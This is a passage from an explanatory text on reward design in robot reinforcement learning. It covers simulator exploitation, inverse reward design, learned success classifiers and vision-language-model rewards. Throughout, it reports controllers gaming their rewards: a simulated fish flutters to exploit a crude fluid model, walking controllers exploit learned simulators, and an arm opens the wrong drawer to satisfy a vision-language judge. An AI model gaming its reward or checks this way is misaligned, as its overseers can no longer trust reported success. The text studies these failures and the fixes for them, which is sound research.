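Here $c$ is positive whenever the robot breaks the constraint. Setting $\epsilon = 0.01$ allows about 36 seconds of violations an hour, and a large violation counts the same as a tiny one. The training program enforces the limit by ending episodes when violations occur. This works because the rewards in that design are never negative, so the robot can't gain by ending an episode early. If each step lost the robot a point, as in the earlier example of the robot that did best by crashing, it could gain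 by breaking the constraint to end the episode.

Limits can also be too rigid. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) gives the example of slamming on the brakes, which passengers dislike but is justified at the sight of an accident. How well a constraint works also depends on its sensor. A 20 °C requirement for room B can't be enforced without some way to measure the temperature there.

### Reward from the exact state

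A finished controller doesn't need its reward, so a training program that runs in simulation can compute the reward from the exact state, even if the real robot could never measure it. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) gives this as one reason nearly all current research on legged robots starts with training in simulation. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) also gives exact object positions to the *critic*, the part of the training program that estimates future reward, while the controller gets only the information it will have on the robot.

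A reward computed from a simulated plant doesn't depend on a sensor, but the controller can gain by exploiting places where the simulated plant performs better than the real one would.

A soft robotic fish shows how that happens. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, rewarded a simulated fish for reducing its exact distance to a target, with a bonus of 1,000 for arriving within 5 cm. The reward was sound, but the water was crude. To save computing time, the fluid model has no wake and calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant, roughly as

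$$F \propto (A \cdot 2\pi f)^2,$$

where $A$ is the size of the stroke and $f$ its frequency. A 30-degree stroke once a second and a 3-degree flutter ten times a second therefore push equally hard. Real fish get thrust from swirling water, which the model leaves out. A controller that commanded the motor directly settled on the flutter.

The team had fitted the fluid model to strokes of 1 to 4 Hz, but the unconstrained controller put only 44 per cent of the power in its tail's velocity below 4 Hz. Limiting the motor's speed didn't help, because the controller used smaller, faster strokes. Smoothing the commands kept 93 per cent of the power below 4 Hz when the fish swam forwards but only 68 per cent in reverse. The design that worked let the controller set the size, offset and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, with a hard ceiling on the frequency, and kept 97 per cent of the power in the range.

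With that ceiling, the controller went straight from the simulator to an outdoor pool, where it came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed runs and 5 of 8 disturbed ones. Nobody ran the fluttering controller on the real fish, so it may have swum well. The simulated controllers also came from different versions of the fluid and motor models. The comparison does show a controller leaving the range in which anyone had checked the physics. Randomly varying the simulator during training is the usual remedy, but it would probably not have prevented this. Maloney and colleagues varied the fluid coefficients by up to 20 per cent, but the simulated water has no wake, whatever the coefficients.

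Some simulators are neural networks trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking controllers for the four-legged robot ANYmal D inside several of these simulators, then tested the controllers in a conventional physics engine.

| Simulator used for training | Return inside that simulator | Episodes with a fall in the physics engine |
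|---|---|---|
| Released by the original developers | 2.07 | 10% |
| Retrained by Singh, first | 5.13 | 100% |
| Retrained by Singh, second | 3.95 | 100% |
| Retrained by Singh, third | 3.79 | 100% |

The simulators were retrained on a recording of 10,000 steps of walking with no falls, so they had no examples of falling to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2 per cent of imagined episodes. Singh then tried a simulator trained on 6 million steps of more varied data, and penalised the controller wherever the simulator's five predictors disagreed. The controller learned to end each imagined episode almost at once, because the penalty exceeded any reward it could get by walking. All of these experiments were run in simulation, on one robot and one gait, and the physics engine used Singh's own model of the robot.

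Ordinary accuracy tests would not have caught the problem. Singh made 18 slightly retrained copies of the released simulator, and every one predicted the next step better than the original, yet 13 produced controllers that couldn't walk. Running a trusted walking controller inside each simulator to see whether it still walked was a better test. That test requires a trusted controller, and all the copies came from the same original.

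Conventional physics engines have faults too. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, describe a robot correctly placing a can in a basket. The engine then wrongly calculates that the can and the basket wall overlap. It corrects the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, and the can shoots off at 22 metres per second. Of one model's 44 failures on five such tasks, 40 contained a fault of this kind. No controller in the study had learned to use it. But 19 successful episodes also contained one, and a can thrown out of the basket may land back in it, so a reward for having the can in the basket could sometimes reinforce the fault. A reward for throwing cans a long way would be riskier, because the fault itself can launch the can at high speed.

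Exact state also helps only if researchers use it. A simulated hand can grip an object by sinking its fingers into it, and the simulator has the data to calculate how deep they go. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) finds that researchers check this depth, if at all, in the human movements the hand is supposed to copy, and never in the trained controller's movements.

One easy test is to run the finished controller in a second physics engine. In *PhySA* (2026), a humanoid controller trained to move more smoothly lost its advantage when only the engine changed. This doesn't prove that the controller was exploiting the first engine, but a gain that appears in only one engine is of little use on a robot. Another approach is to correct the simulator in the situations the controller reaches. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) feeds each improved controller's runs back into a learned video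 simulator, and reports that success on a real robot improved by 36.7 and 26.6 per cent on two tasks after two rounds. *WoVR* (2026) also updates its simulator as the controller changes, and starts imagined runs from selected key moments so that errors have less time to build up. Simply making the simulator more realistic has drawbacks, according to *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026). The measurements behind a realistic model often suit only one simulator, which ties a team to it, and the more faithful model can be harder to learn in.

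### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these designs still take the written reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats it as evidence of what the designer wants, which is good only for the situations the designer had in mind.

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps spent on grass. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote down and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals that result when a robot follows them in the training environment. The probability that the designer's true weights are $w$ is then

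$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; P(w)\,\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_v)\,dv.$$

The numerator is large if the behaviour produced by the written reward earns a high reward under $w$. The denominator $Z(w)$ sums the same quantity over every reward $v$ that the designer could have written, so dividing by it keeps a $w$ from scoring well just because it rates all behaviour highly. The number $\beta$ sets how competent the designer is assumed to be.

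Testing the two-room formula only in summer, for instance, gives no evidence about the weight on room B's error. Suppose that weight could be 0, 0.5 or 1, and the robot plans for the worst of these. On a winter day, the penalty could be 256 if it leaves room B cold, but about 6.4 at most if it heats the room. The robot therefore heats room B, even though the written weight is 0. This only works if room B's temperature is one of the features.

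Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in Lavaland, a grid where a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps also had 5 per cent lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that followed the written reward often drove through the lava. One that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning mostly avoided it, because rewards that penalise lava were as consistent with the designer's choice as rewards that don't. In another version, two sets of sensor features agreed everywhere in training but disagreed about some test cells, where one set indicated grass and the other a target. The cautious robot preferred a target on which both sets agreed.

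A harder version described each cell with 50 raw numbers and had no feature for lava. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target and the written reward used only those labels. The method then had to find weights on the raw numbers that explained the same behaviour and estimate how uncertain those weights were.

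The method is hard to scale because calculating $Z(w)$ requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, to find how a robot would behave under it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a sample of possible rewards, or replaced the integral with one over trajectories, but both shortcuts still require planning. They also assumed that rewards are linear in the features. If the features are the red, green and blue values of a picture, probably no weighting comes close to what the designer wants.

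A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. Worst-case planning also depends on which behaviour is assigned a value of zero, because a guaranteed zero looks safe next to anything uncertain. Setting zero at the average features from training worked best in these tests, but that may be because the test maps were so similar to the training map. In later work, including *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the system asks the designer questions to narrow the range of possible rewards.

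### Learned success classifiers

Many robot tasks provide only camera images, with no convenient list of features. The usual solution is to train a classifier on pictures of success and base the reward on its output. *SERL* (2024) describes a reward of $\log p(e \mid s)$, where $p(e \mid s)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the task is done.

The controller can then learn to reach states that fool the classifier. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), how easily it does so depends on the failures in the training pictures, and only a set of failures covering every possible state would rule it out in advance. Nobody has such a set. A classifier trained on a few hundred pictures of a closed pot and a few hundred of an untouched table, for example, may accept a lid hovering above the pot because none of those pictures show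 that failure.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018), or VICE, gets the missing failures from the controller. After each round of training, VICE adds every state the controller has visited to the classifier's data as a failure, then retrains the classifier. Genuine successes get the wrong label too, but they still earn more reward because they also match the success examples. Suppose 300 of the controller's pictures show the hovering lid and none of the success examples do. The classifier's best estimate for that picture drops to 0. If the controller later produces 300 pictures of a closed pot, and 300 success examples look the same, the best estimate there is 0.5.

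On its simulated tasks, VICE beat a fixed classifier whose failure examples came from random movement, by a wide margin on two of them. However, *REBOOT* (2023), which trained robot hands using VICE's approach, needed strong regularisation to keep the classifier stable. *Self-Improving Robots* (2023) warns that a classifier which gets too good at spotting the robot's own states gives almost no reward anywhere, so the robot has nothing to guide it. The alternative in the 2019 work is to ask a person during training which of a modest number of states are successes.

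Negative examples can't correct for a camera's blind spot. If a hovering lid and a closed one look identical from the camera's position, they get the same estimate however the examples are labeled, so the fix is to add a second camera with a different view.

### Vision-language models as reward

A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, can judge a robot's attempt at a task from a written instruction, without example pictures of success. It also makes mistakes that a person would catch at once. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to a run in which the robot successfully opened a drawer.

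Controllers find these mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to fit a nut, using only a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The reward rose steadily during training, but the arm never completed the task.

Gumbsch and colleagues address this by improving the instruction before training. A second model rewrites it up to 100 times, and the program tests each version on clips from a few expert demonstrations. The score is the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips correctly accepted. This score can be exploited too, because an instruction that makes the judging model reject every clip earns 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. The search rarely recovers from such an instruction, so they restart it several times and keep the best result. They report better controllers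 in simulation and on a real arm that puts a lid on a pot. But the demonstrations contain only competent behaviour, so they can't be used to test the judging model on failures that only a learning controller would produce.

*A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward model whose training data includes failures, with many examples of stalled progress and of instructions that don't match the video. Success rates on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 episodes. This gain is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the added failures contributed.

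A rising success rate can be misleading. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using rewards from a model called Robometer. For comparison, they trained other controllers using the simulator's exact record of whether the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the controllers on a real robot arm, 120 times for each kind of reward.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong one instead |
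|---|---|---|
| None (starting controller) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer gave good success rates, but it was barely better than chance at telling a success from a failure involving the wrong drawer. Given one random success and one random failure of that kind from the starting controller in simulation, it scored the success higher 54 per cent of the time. Across all failures the figure was 85 per cent, but in most of those runs the arm achieved very little.

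Under mild training that keeps the controller close to where it started, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. In simulation, the starting controller's successful runs averaged 0.64, its wrong-drawer runs 0.61 and all its runs 0.32. Wrong-drawer runs therefore became more common along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and runs that achieved nothing became less common.

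An engineer can check a reward without any training by running the starting controller a few hundred times, labelling the outcomes, and seeing whether any bad outcome scores above the runs it could replace. The check was right in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main comparisons, seven of which they had predicted beforehand. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong block, and training raised the rate of this error from 20 to 69 per cent. The engineer still has to think of a bad outcome to label it.

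The last row of the table is their fix. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the pictures again and uses Robometer to score the new ones. An arm that has opened the wrong drawer then appears to have done nothing. Cancelling the reward whenever another drawer moved failed because successful runs also nudge the other drawers. Re-rendering needs a simulator that can move objects back, and it only corrects for changes to objects the instruction doesn't mention. If the arm could get an undeserved high score with the middle drawer itself, perhaps by blocking the camera's view of it, the new pictures would show the same thing as the old ones.
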